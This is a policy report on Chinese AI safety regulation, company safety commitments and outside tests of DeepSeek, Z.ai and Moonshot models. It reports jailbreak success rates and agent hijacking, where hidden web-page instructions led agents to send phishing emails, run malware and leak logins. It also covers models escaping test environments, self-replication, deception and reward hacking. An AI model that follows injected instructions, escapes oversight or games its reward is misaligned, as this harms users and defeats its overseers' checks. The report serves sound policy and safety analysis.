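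Chinese regulation has come closest to addressing loss of control in its guidelines on AI agents, which the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued jointly in May 2026. Developers must improve their ability to discover, interrupt and block improper behaviour and to recover from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The three agencies list "operational loss of control" among the risks, along with data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. The phrase best fits the narrower sense of loss of control in the glossary, although the ability to interrupt an agent would help with both senses. The guidelines carry less legal weight than a formal ministry rule, but a company that needs the CAC's approval for its products has good reason to follow them.

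| Instrument | Force | Main concern | Relevance to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding ministry rule | Content, data, users' rights | Slight; exempts systems not offered to the public |
| Test requirements (2024, national standard 2025) | Recommended, but used for registration | Content and discrimination | No required tests for weapons or loss of control |
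| Emergency-response guidelines (2025) | Guidance | Misinformation, attacks on services | Indirect |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment (2026) | Binding law | Support for AI and its supervision | Basis for later rules; no new duties for developers |
| Agent guidelines (May 2026) | Joint policy of three agencies | Agents' behaviour and permissions | Direct on stopping agents, general in wording |
| Rules on human-like AI (July 2026) | Binding rule | Emotional dependence, minors | Almost none |
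| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | All classes of risk | Direct and detailed |

In October 2026 AI Safety in China also reported new controls on exporting AI models, which it did not expect to end open-weight releases.

Those of these documents that address catastrophic risk more directly are less binding. This is partly because Chinese regulators often publish guidance first and make it binding later. For example, some labelling standards that TC260 planned in January 2025 to implement version 1.0 had taken effect by that autumn, and they now require companies to label AI-generated content.

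### The AI Safety Working Group

TC260 formed a dedicated AI Safety Working Group (WG9) on 20 March 2026. AI Safety in China reports that a group for emerging technologies had previously handled most of TC260's AI safety work, alongside fields such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre.

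At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. Four days later the committee published six priorities for 2026:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature companies' AI security is
- the security of human-like interactive services
- agent safety
- AI safety guardrails
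- data security and personal information

Weapons and loss of control do not appear by name, but work on agents and guardrails could help address both. Grading matters for the reason the invented scores illustrate. The group must also propose a system of AI safety standards. The existing plan, from January 2025, implements version 1.0, so a revised plan would show which of the newer warnings TC260 intends to turn into standards.

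The work on agents is the furthest along. According to The Standard's longer version of the Reuters report, China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, called the first of its kind in the world. A 2026 report on agent security had proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. It dealt mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But it also included limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about losing control.

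A security scare over OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, had added urgency to the drafters' work. The industry ministry warned about the agent in February, and CNCERT did so in March. CNCERT described attacks in which hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into leaking data, and cases in which it misunderstood what its user wanted. The Ministry of State Security published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the topic drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. TC260 then drafted a guide to using OpenClaw safely. The authorities responded within weeks to a product that people were already using, but they have not yet had to do the same for a model with dangerous knowledge of biology.

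On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, also raised a more advanced danger, saying that people should be particularly vigilant about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

### CAICT's ranking and its tests

The study that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority is almost certainly CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Research Report* for 2025. AI Safety in China attributes the ranking to "a major state-affiliated think tank" that had also found most coding models poorly protected against use in cyberattacks, and CAICT published security test results for coding models in 2025. The edition on CAICT's website is dated January 2026 and has the same title as the translation in ChinAI.

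The ranking took likelihood into account, but the TC260 grades do not, so a powerful, widely used system could get a high TC260 grade even if nobody expects it to fail soon. A sector regulator with a small staff would probably combine the two approaches and could leave out loss of control as a result.

CAICT's own testing followed a similar course. Its 2024 safety benchmark for AI models included categories such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". The results it published in May 2025 covered only hallucination, which is when a model states false things as fact. All 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time in CAICT's 2025 results. The only other results it published that year were for coding models.

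In February 2026, CAICT released a second version of the benchmark with a section on frontier safety. It covers models' self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. The first results, on agents that run on phones and similar devices, showed little harmful content, but many systems could not reliably refuse unsafe tasks. CAICT has so far published results without naming the models, so the public can't tell which companies' models have this problem.

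Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair of TC260's working group. Through him, the think tank can directly inform the committee that writes the standards, both with its judgement that loss of control is unlikely soon and with its new experience of testing for it.

### Are the state's safety statements empty?

Chinese regulators have turned concerns about political content, labelling and emotional dependence into duties, and companies have changed or withdrawn products as a result. The claim that China's safety statements are empty is therefore wrong when applied to the state as a whole. Wen Yuheng called the framework a "ruler" that regulators can use to measure companies, although it is not a mandatory law. Companies also have a reason to follow it, since the CAC both guides the framework and registers generative AI services.

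The claim is still partly right for catastrophic risk. TC260 first warned in September 2024 that AI might compete with humans for control. Two years later, no binding Chinese rule requires developers to test for that danger or report signs of it, and there is no public record of a penalty for neglecting it. By contrast, the framework's labelling measures became enforceable standards in about a year.

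Part of the delay comes from technical difficulty rather than negligence. Officials can check whether a video carries a label, but scientists have no agreed way to measure whether a model would resist shutdown. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of such tests as immature everywhere, but they also judge that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind the American one. The United States has no unified federal rules either, and OhmyNews describes state laws, such as California's, and companies' voluntary policies as filling the gap.

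A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 said the Chinese government was considering AI safety but had not made up its mind about it. China has since been drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, which suggests some movement. If the finished standard covers only leaked data and misused permissions, the warnings about AI escaping control will remain advice. If it also requires a shutdown mechanism that the agent cannot disable, China will have its first enforceable rule against loss of control, and the CAC will have to show it is willing to keep a popular product that breaks the rule off the market.

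## What have Chinese AI companies promised on safety, and what do they do?

No binding Chinese rule requires companies to test their models for weapons knowledge or loss of control, so how carefully a developer handles those dangers depends on its own promises and choices. Most leading Chinese developers have signed safety promises, but few publish evidence that they keep them. In the second half of 2026, some began to accept trade-offs for safety, mainly to limit how much their models can help hackers.

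### The Seoul and Beijing promises

Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Concordia AI counts three Chinese signatories.

A larger group signed a domestic text on 24 December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT, launched its AI Safety Commitments with 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. They agreed to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's development, and in particular to:

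- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test rigorously, for example by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses
- strengthen data security
- secure their AI software and hardware
- become more transparent and let outsiders exercise oversight
- advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and embodied AI

Concordia AI notes that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on thresholds. A company that promises to test for dangers and reduce them, but sets no threshold, hasn't said how much remaining danger should stop a release.

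CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as references. The choice of two American documents suggests that no Chinese company yet had an equivalent. CAICT wanted the answers for a collection of best practices. The commitments have no binding enforcement, so a signatory that ignored them risked little beyond embarrassment.

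In early February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on agent safety, again under the alliance. When the agent OpenClaw caused alarm a few weeks later, the alliance began security tests on the cloud providers that hosted it, according to AI Safety in China. These tests went further than asking companies for reports.

The state also relies on trust in AI developers. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI (2026) that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red teaming and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

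### What the companies publish

By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of transparency. Even if the other ten ran tests, neither outsiders nor customers who build on their models can check the results.

Safety information is missing, for example, from Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the document that describes its August 2026 model to users. The card reports the model's scores on three benchmarks of hacking ability and explains in detail how the testers kept the model from cheating. But it has no section on safety evaluations, does not report how often the model refuses to attack software, and mentions no risk threshold, although Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments.

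For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale technological risks, compiles evidence sheets from company documents, and a panel of outside experts grades each company on them. The institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records, for example, whether testers compared a model with human experts and whether an outside laboratory took part. American companies lose marks too. The institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies do not set out the specific methods they use to model how harm could occur.

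In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba Cloud a D−. But two American companies, xAI and Meta, also received a D, so the gap is between three American companies and the other five.

The index is poorly suited to Chinese companies because it rewards voluntary policies and published detail, which are less customary in China, and gives little credit for the tests a Chinese company must submit to the CAC. Those tests take real work, although ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes Matt Sheehan as saying that companies spend the overwhelming majority of the effort on content. A D grade is therefore good evidence that a company discloses little, but weaker evidence of how it handles safety internally.

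Incidents are even harder to see. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. He adds that China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious ones to the authorities, but not to the public.

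Colville therefore looked at what the companies admit in their technical papers. The papers describe agents that used network access their test environments already allowed, and agents that crashed internal systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside organisation.

Even a company that wants to disclose the software flaws its models find may not be free to. Z.ai published a list of such flaws and said it included only those that were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, where the company now says that future findings will go through state vulnerability databases.

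### What outside testers found

CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models in 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. In ratings released in July, it classed two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". All three companies had signed the commitments about seven months earlier.

AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time under advanced prompt attacks, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

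Those are poor results for companies that had promised rigorous testing, but they are limited evidence of Chinese carelessness. CAICT reported no results for American models to compare them with, and the public can't match most of the results to a specific model. In its 2026 round, companies register and receive certificates, so those with the weakest safeguards can stay out.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares countries. The first edition, launched in late 2025, covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It assesses the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each, it calculates a Risk Index, which rises with a model's dangerous abilities and falls with its safeguards. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, risk rose sharply in all four areas over the previous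 year.

Concordia's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 in July and reported in August that the indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. Part of the rise may come from new tests in version 2.0 rather than from new models.

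The split between misuse and loss of control plausibly exists because failures of the first kind are easier to notice. A company can train a model to refuse requests about explosives or malware, and regulators and customers notice when it doesn't refuse. But few customers notice whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The platform includes American models too, so the stagnation is a problem across the field, and Chinese companies are not solely responsible for it.

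### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests the harder step of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's 24.4% but well behind the two American models.

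Z.ai's model card describes its model's hacking ability as "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai must therefore have expected the ability to improve, though the speed may have surprised it.

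Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights on schedule, after spending about two weeks on safety evaluation and hardening, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). The licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai. It can't stop a criminal who downloads the weights from misusing them, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people use them.

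Z.ai's two-week delay was short, and the company announced its length before the evaluation, so it looks more like time to prepare defenders than time to decide whether to release at all. It was still a commercial sacrifice, because customers had to wait in a crowded market, and the law did not require it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic go further with their most capable hacking models, requiring organisations to register for access indefinitely.

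Z.ai argues that openness helps defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the site's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on American models blocked their requests. Z.ai also offers free scans to maintainers of open-source software. These benefits are real, but Z.ai could also provide them by running the model on its own servers for vetted users.

### Moonshot weakens Kimi, ByteDance hires

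When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

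Nobody outside the company had verified those figures, and the reduced model still outperformed its predecessor. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts the model's hacking ability only a few points below that of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier also weakens each time a competitor releases a stronger closed model, because that raises the level at which Moonshot would hold back.

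Even so, this action involved the biggest sacrifice of the three. Moonshot sells its model for programming, yet it gave up part of a related skill. It did so by changing the training data, which is harder to reverse than a refusal that users can train away. Six months earlier, Kimi K2.5 had done badly at refusing requests about weapons, so Moonshot's practice seems to have changed within the year, at least on hacking.

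By mid-October 2026, Seed, the AI research unit of TikTok's owner ByteDance, had formed an Alignment and Preparedness team and was recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. Seed promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* cites the state-backed newspaper The Paper as reporting that Seed was the first Chinese frontier laboratory with a safety and alignment division.

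If The Paper is right, that reflects badly on the companies that had promised dedicated safety teams almost two years earlier. But they may have content and security teams that The Paper didn't count, and the claim makes ByteDance look good. Ten hires is a small number for a company of ByteDance's size. The promise of computing capacity matters more, because safety researchers can't test a frontier model without it, but ByteDance has yet to show that it keeps this promise.

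### Does open release show carelessness?

Lawfare cites research from May 2026 showing how quickly people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. It also cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute concluded defenders have only a short time before today's best hacking abilities are available without safeguards. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

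The American government has published the largest body of tests of Chinese models. According to Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, which argues for restricting these models, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has issued five reports on them since January 2025 and found consistently weak safeguards. CAISI's most striking results concern DeepSeek. Outsiders could test the models partly because the weights were public.

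Chinese companies had strong commercial reasons to publish their models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that, as followers, they gave up revenue to win trust and users abroad through openness. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing gains too, because open models spread Chinese technical standards in the developing world. Companies could publish for these reasons without being indifferent to risk. When Chinese models were far weaker than the best closed ones, publishing them added little to what an attacker could already do.

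That defence weakens as the gap closes. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University argue that open-source models do not yet urgently need regulation, but that a jump in ability could quickly change this. They find that China lacks adequate ways to assess such models or track their spread. They propose a permanent risk assessment centre that would sort models by ability and reach, with special attention to those that could pose serious threats if used maliciously. A company that publishes a model near the frontier without such an assessment exposes everyone to risk, whatever its motives.

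### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export control list. The draft was open for public comment until 15 November. Companies already have to register any covered transfer before it takes place.

According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, part of the draft would ban the export of AI with high success rates in generating and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping test environments or copying itself. To know whether the ban covers a model, a company would have to test for escape and self-replication, which no Chinese rule has so far required.

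A larger group of models would need a licence. A frontier model falls into it if it meets any one of three criteria:

- its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first limit, and that the largest was at about a fifth of it. Four models had passed the second limit, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.

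The commerce ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, a sceptical commentary, argues that the controls are a tool for leverage. It points out that the list includes chip designs and computing clusters that carry no risk of misuse, and that foreigners could still use the same models through a Chinese provider's service.

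The list's breadth supports that reading, since only part of it is obviously connected to accidents or attacks. The exemption for hosted services is ambiguous, because it keeps foreign users dependent on a Chinese company but also lets that company refuse requests and close accounts, as a safety regulator would want. The draft probably serves both purposes.

The draft's effect on open release is likely to be modest. The ministry promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source technology. The draft also does not apply to anything already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. Moonshot planned to release the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November, 11 days before the consultation closed, although it may have chosen the date for other reasons.

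The draft also covers only exports. A company could still build a model that copies itself and use it inside China. If Beijing enforced the ban, it would give foreigners real protection from hackers using Chinese models, but it would do little to prevent a loss of control that began in a Chinese data centre.

### American companies by the same measures

| | Chinese companies | American companies |
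|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Few publish results | The leading three publish detailed results; others much less |
| Strongest hacking models | Z.ai published the weights after two weeks; Moonshot removed training data first | OpenAI and Anthropic limit access to registered organisations |
| Serious incidents | Known only from technical papers | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their agents |
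| Promise to stop | Three signed the Seoul thresholds | Anthropic withdrew its own pledge in 2026 |

The last row complicates any simple ranking. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The news outlet Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The American company with the best safety grade thus adopted the reasoning that Western writers attribute to Beijing in the racing claim.

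The Chinese industry commitments are so general that, unlike the promise Anthropic published and later changed, most of them could be abandoned by a company without outsiders noticing.

The American companies have been open about incidents, but they also had serious ones to disclose. There is no public record of a Chinese model breaking into another company's systems, but Chinese companies have less computing capacity and weaker agents, and they have no duty to tell the public about such incidents.

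### The careless-developer claim

The claim that Chinese AI developers are careless is largely right for the period up to 2025. Companies signed a pledge to test rigorously and be transparent, then published almost nothing about their models' dangerous abilities. CAICT, a state body with no interest in embarrassing them, found that most of the coding models it tested were poorly protected against misuse. Companies may have done more safety work than they disclosed, but they can't expect credit for tests they keep private.

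By late 2026 the claim no longer fits every company. To reduce the risk of cyberattacks, Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability and Z.ai delayed a release that it could lawfully have made immediately. That danger was already visible, and the state was paying attention to it. Neither company has announced similar limits for biological weapons, where a single leaked capability could do more harm, or for loss of control, where Concordia found that no developers anywhere had made progress.

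Chinese AI companies differ from American ones in degree, and how much depends on the American company. They disclose less than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they release strong models with fewer ways to limit any damage. They look much like xAI and Meta. They are behind, short of chips and dependent on openness to win users, which explains much of their conduct and would push an American company in the same position towards the same choices.

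## What do tests of DeepSeek's models show?

Much of the evidence that Chinese developers are careless comes from tests of DeepSeek's models. In January 2025 the company released R1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. By 24 January R1 shared first place with models from OpenAI and Google on one version of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, and by September people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model there, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it was built on.

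R1 was therefore a strong Chinese model that anyone could examine without asking DeepSeek. Testers have mostly measured how often DeepSeek's models help with malicious requests and how easily attackers can divert agents built on them.

### Cisco's fifty prompts

Cisco, an American network equipment and security software company, published a test of R1 with the University of Pennsylvania on 31 January 2025, judging by a Fortune (2025) report from two days later. The researchers drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and searched for a jailbreak for each with an automated program. R1 complied with all 50 requests.

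Cisco compared R1 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to SecurityWeek. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against o1 and 36% against Claude, Capacity reports. They succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-4o. Llama, an American open-weight model, did almost as badly as R1, with attacks succeeding 96% of the time, according to Futurism.

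With 50 prompts, each one counts for two percentage points, so Llama resisted only two more prompts than R1 did. A model with a true failure rate of 94% would still fail all 50 prompts in about one such test in twenty. The test therefore shows that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1 or Claude, but not that it was worse than Llama.

HarmBench's seven categories include copyright violations as well as chemical weapons and cybercrime, so a failure on one of its prompts is not always dangerous. The comparison models also date from 2024.

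Cisco had a commercial interest in the result. It sells a security product, AI Defense, and its post advises companies to buy third-party protection for their AI applications. That doesn't change the count of 50 out of 50, but it may help to explain why Cisco warned about DeepSeek in particular when Llama had done nearly as badly. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". But it had tested only the finished model, so it could not separate the effect of those methods from that of a simple lack of safety training.

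### Anthropic's biological-weapons test

Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a more worrying result to ChinaTalk in early February 2025. Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model was about the worst Anthropic had ever tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information. He didn't name the version, but Representative Haley Stevens identified it as R1 in a question included in the record of a June 2025 congressional hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025).

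Amodei did not say how many questions were asked, how the models scored or which other models were tested. This makes his account weaker evidence than Cisco's test, although the subject of his account matters far more for catastrophic risk. Despite the missing safeguards, he did not think the models of early 2025 were "literally dangerous in this way", but he expected that they might be later that year or the next.

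Anthropic's unpublished test deserves some caution because the company competes with DeepSeek, and in the same interview Amodei argued for banning sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a reduced-performance chip. But he also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, and he addressed his warning to DeepSeek's engineers as well as to American officials.

### CAISI's evaluation of 2025

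The American government's testing centre, CAISI, published a larger evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four recent American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks in all. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight, like Llama in Cisco's test.

The jailbreak figures that Anthropic cites come from this CAISI evaluation, in which R1-0528 complied 94% of the time and the American models 8%. CAISI considered R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model. V3.1 was the most capable of the three, so security had not improved along with capability.

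CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions divert an agent from the task its user gave it. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

This is a serious weakness for anyone who gives such an agent access to a company's email. It differs from loss of control, in which an agent obeys nobody, because a hijacked agent still obeys the attacker.

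CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, and treated this as a possible threat to national security. The American agency's report thus covered both political content and hacking, much as Chinese regulators group the two under *anquan*. The finding about party narratives is relevant to propaganda and censorship, but not to catastrophic risk.

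CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese companies. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Cisco had different interests from CAISI, and its result with R1 points the same way as CAISI's.

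### V4 in 2026

DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, was harder to misuse with a simple request but still easy to misuse with deliberate attacks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that it refused every direct harmful request, but 98% to 100% of their attacks succeeded in each area tested, from weapons of mass destruction to terrorism.

The three work for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They tested only V4 Pro, so their result cannot rank it against competitors. But they used DeepSeek's official developer interface, not a modified copy of the weights, so the weakness cannot be blamed on users who had removed the safeguards. They also found that a weakness already public in the preceding model remained. R1's failures could have come from inexperience or haste, but a known weakness that persisted more than a year after Cisco and Anthropic had raised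 the alarm is harder to excuse.

CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 but reported only on its abilities and cost. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, close to GPT-5. DeepSeek's own benchmarks had placed it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro would solve 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

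Weak safeguards can do less harm in a less capable model, and a criminal seeking the best help with hacking would have preferred an American model, if its safeguards let him use it. But V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested up to then, and it came out within the period when Amodei had expected models to become dangerous.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Publicly known hijacking attacks never worked on it. It also answered sensitive questions about biology less often than the other Chinese models, though still far more often than the American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on software.

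CAISI tested the closed American models with their makers' filters on and the Chinese models with no added filter, to match how people would use each kind. The comparison therefore reflects the products more than how carefully each company trained its model. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models on its own servers, and it warns that the companies' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards. If it tested R1-0528 the same way in 2025, the 94% figure may overstate how easily someone could misuse DeepSeek's own chatbot. CAISI also cautions that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

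### What DeepSeek has published about safety

DeepSeek devoted a section of the supplement to its R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), to testing the model's safety. The paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, with the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as corresponding author. DeepSeek also acknowledged that open release brings a risk of misuse.

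The section describes a filter on DeepSeek's own service. After each exchange, the system checks the user's question for listed keywords. If it finds one, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which judges it against 11 safety standards and decides whether to withdraw the answer. Several of the standards forbid help with weapons, drugs, controlled biochemicals, hacking or terrorism. Others reflect Chinese regulation. Answers must follow local policies, must not explain how to bypass network restrictions, and must not predict earthquakes or stock market crashes.

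The team compared R1 and V3 with four other models on six public benchmarks. The table gives the scores for HarmBench, where the filter made the most difference, and the average across all six. Higher scores are safer.

| Model | HarmBench | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| R1 with filter | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| R1 without filter | 35.0 | 85.9 |
| V3 with filter | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| V3 without filter | 67.0 | 91.5 |
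| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 83.0 | 95.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| o1 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 92.2 |

R1 looks about as safe as its American competitors with the filter, but comes last without it. The team counted a refusal by the filter as a safe answer, and the figures for other companies' models also include whatever filters those companies use. Customers of DeepSeek's chatbot get something like the filtered model, while people who download the weights get the unfiltered one unless they build their own filter, as the team advises developers to do.

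These figures bring DeepSeek's account closer to Cisco's than the averages suggest. The team attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. But copyright is only one of the seven categories, so lyrics alone probably can't account for a score of 35. R1 was also developed from the same base model as V3 but scored 32 points lower without the filter, which gives some support to Cisco's suspicion about training methods. Much of that difference comes from the reasoning R1 shows before its answer, since the unfiltered score rose to 58.0 when the testers hid it.

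DeepSeek also wrote its own test of 1,120 questions, with 20 in Chinese and the same 20 in English for each of 28 topics. Without DeepSeek's filter, V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of the questions, compared with 22.0% for GPT-4o, 10.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.0% for o1, though o1 refused half of all the questions. On illegal activities, the filter cut V3's unsafe answers from 17.3% to 3.2% but raised its refusals from 13.9% to 35.5%. DeepSeek uses the filter on its own service despite the added refusals.

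The 28 topics include violence, cybercrime, threats to national security, cults, gambling and marriage ethics. None is named for biological or chemical weapons, or for models deceiving their developers or acting without permission. The test may include a question about making a pathogen, but with 20 questions per topic in each language it could hardly examine the subject in depth. It covers similar topics to the tests Chinese regulators require.

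DeepSeek collected most of the public benchmark scores in April 2025, about three months after it released R1, so those comparisons cannot have influenced its decision to publish the weights. The company may have run other tests before the release. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a scholar who wrote a critical review of the study, objects that the main text covers the training data in a single sentence, even though the supplement runs to 83 pages.

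DeepSeek published a table in which its most famous model ranked last. A company concerned only with its image would have published just the filtered scores.

### Reward hacking

DeepSeek has also written about reward hacking, a problem closer to loss of control. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted. For instance, if the scoring system favoured long, confident answers, the model would learn to produce them whether or not they were right.

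*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI projects developed, quotes DeepSeek's original R1 report of January 2025 on reward hacking. Developers usually score a model's answers during training with a second neural network, called a reward model. DeepSeek's researchers rejected this method for R1's main reasoning training because they had found it could suffer from reward hacking when training was very large. They also gave up on using a model to score each step of the reasoning, because this "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

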